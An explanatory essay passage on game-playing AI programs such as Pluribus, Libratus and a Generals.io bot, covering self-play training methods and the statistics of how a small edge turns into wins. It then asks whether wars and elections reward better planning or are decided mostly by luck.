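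Practice can also skip the parts of a game that teach a program little. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) started some practice games from positions recorded during skilled play, so the program did not first have to learn how to reach them. They tested this on small games such as Kuhn poker, which they lengthened by making players walk across a grid to carry out each action. With the same amount of computation, the method produced less exploitable strategies in games where useful positions were hard to reach.

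Starting practice games in the middle of recorded ones can distort what a program learns about hidden information. If the recorded players rarely bluffed, a program that starts after one of their bets will mostly face good hands and learn to fold too often. Lanier and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network an input that showed whether each practice game had begun at the normal start. In the final test, they used only the way it had learned to play from the normal start.

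Their method still needs a simulator that can start from any position. They also used artificial records. They write that it is still computationally infeasible to find near-equilibrium strategies for games as large as StarCraft.

The reply is therefore stronger on the amount of practice than on the simulator. Ataraxos needed far fewer games than DeepNash, and training only on the moves that mattered most helped it learn more from each game. But both new methods still rely on practice in a simulator, and nobody can yet build a whole-war simulator that is known to be accurate.

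### What an edge is worth in a few trials

Even a program that has practised enough may not win a short contest. If a player wins a certain amount per hand on average, the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of hands, n. The effect of luck grows only with the square root of n, for the reason given with the standard-error formula in the first section. The chance of being ahead after n hands is therefore roughly

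Φ(edge × √n ÷ spread)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(1.96) is 97.5%.

Pluribus's estimated edge was 0.048 big blinds per hand. The table uses an assumed spread of 10 big blinds for Pluribus, close to the figure of about 9 implied by the chips in its match. Libratus had an edge of 0.147 big blinds per hand, and the table uses a spread of 13 for it, taken from earlier simulations of two-player poker.

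| Hands | Chance of being ahead with Pluribus's edge | Chance of being ahead with Libratus's edge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 94% | Almost 100% |

A player with Pluribus's edge needs about 167,000 hands for a 97.5% chance of being ahead. At the pace of the Pluribus match, that would take 200 days. With Libratus's edge, about 30,000 hands are enough.

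Pluribus finished its 10,000 hands behind in actual chips. By this calculation, a player with its edge would finish behind almost a third of the time. The AIVAT correction reduced the spread to about 2.5 big blinds, which helped the researchers measure Pluribus's skill, but a player playing for real money wins or loses the uncorrected amount.

The edge is also uncertain. The chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands would be 59% if the true edge were one standard error below the estimate, and 77% if it were one standard error above.

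The Generals.io program won 74% of its single games against Mithraaaa. At that rate, it would win a best-of-15 series about 98% of the time. Its training games averaged about 730 turns, or six minutes at the site's speed. A poker player might play 20 hands in that time, and a player with Pluribus's edge would be ahead after 20 hands about 51% of the time.

Part of the difference is that a Generals.io game contains hundreds of decisions whose effects build on each other. Captured land produces more soldiers, which can capture more land, so a small early mistake can decide the game. In the poker matches, the players started every hand with the same number of chips, so winning one hand gave no advantage in the next.

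How often the better player wins also depends on the opponent. The Generals.io program won 88% of its games against people rated below 80 on the site, but 70% against those rated 100 or more. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, because good Stratego play involves a lot of randomness. This is one reason they arranged 20 games against Niemeijer.

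### Are wars more like a hand of poker or a long game?

The value of better play therefore depends on how much of an outcome is luck. AIVAT can measure this for poker, but nobody can measure it for a war, because the odds of the chance events are unknown and the war can't be replayed. There are reasons both for and against thinking that luck largely decides wars and elections.

**A long conflict contains many small decisions.** A war may involve thousands of patrols, air missions and supply convoys, and a political campaign may contact millions of voters. A small advantage in each could add up, as it does over 100,000 hands of poker. Gains can also build on each other. For example, an army that captures a port can use it to bring in supplies for the next battle.

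This argument depends on whether the luck in each decision is independent. Suppose the better side gains 0.1 on average in each engagement, with a spread of 1. Now add a second kind of luck that shifts every engagement in the war by the same amount, with a spread of 0.2. Examples might be a mistaken belief about the enemy's weapons, or a recession before an election. The chance that the better side comes out ahead is then

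Φ(n × 0.1 ÷ √(n × 1² + n² × 0.2²))

| Engagements | Independent luck only | With shared luck as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 84% | 67% |
| 400 | 98% | 69% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 69% |

With shared luck, the chance never rises much above 69%, however long the war lasts. The numbers are invented, but any amount of shared luck would impose some limit. A fault in the simulator used to train a planning program would have the same effect, because it would bias every plan in the same direction.

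**The most important choices come up rarely.** A government may decide only once whether to invade a neighbour, and a party leader may fight only two or three elections. A strategy that is best on average can still go badly in a single trial. In the earlier convoy example, if Blue has one convoy to send and Red is waiting on the coast, Blue's best mixture of the two roads gives a one-in-three chance of losing ten trucks. If the trucks were lost, the commander would have to explain why choosing at random was the right plan.

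**A heavy loss can end the contest early.** In a poker game where players don't get new chips for each hand, the chance of eventually going broke is roughly e^(−2 × edge × chips ÷ spread²), if the edge and spread stay the same. Edge is a player's average win per hand, and spread is the standard deviation of the results. A player with Pluribus's edge who starts with 1,000 big blinds and keeps playing goes broke about 38% of the time. With 5,000, the chance falls below 1%. A large country can survive enough defeats to benefit from better planning, but a small one may not.

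**The weaker side can try to shorten the contest.** Libratus's opponents had agreed to play 120,000 hands. In the table above, the weaker side would win 46% of the time if a single engagement decided the war, but only 2% after 400 engagements with independent luck. A country that knows it is worse at planning than its enemy therefore has a reason to stake everything on a surprise attack.

Raising the chance of winning a war from 50% to 52% is worth 2% of everything that depends on the result, which could justify an expensive program. But nobody could tell from the results whether the program worked, because it would take about 2,500 wars for the edge to be two standard errors above zero. Even a much better program would be hard to recognise. Suppose a government thinks a program is equally likely to give it a 74% or a 50% chance of victory. After one victory, it should raise its probability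 that the program gives the 74% chance from 50% to only about 60%.

The outcome of a whole war or election probably depends too much on shared luck and a few large decisions for the better player to win as reliably as in Generals.io. Some tasks within a war, such as routing supplies or intercepting missiles, come up often enough for a small edge to add up and for developers to collect the records they need to check a simulator. Decisions about whether to start a war come up too rarely for either.
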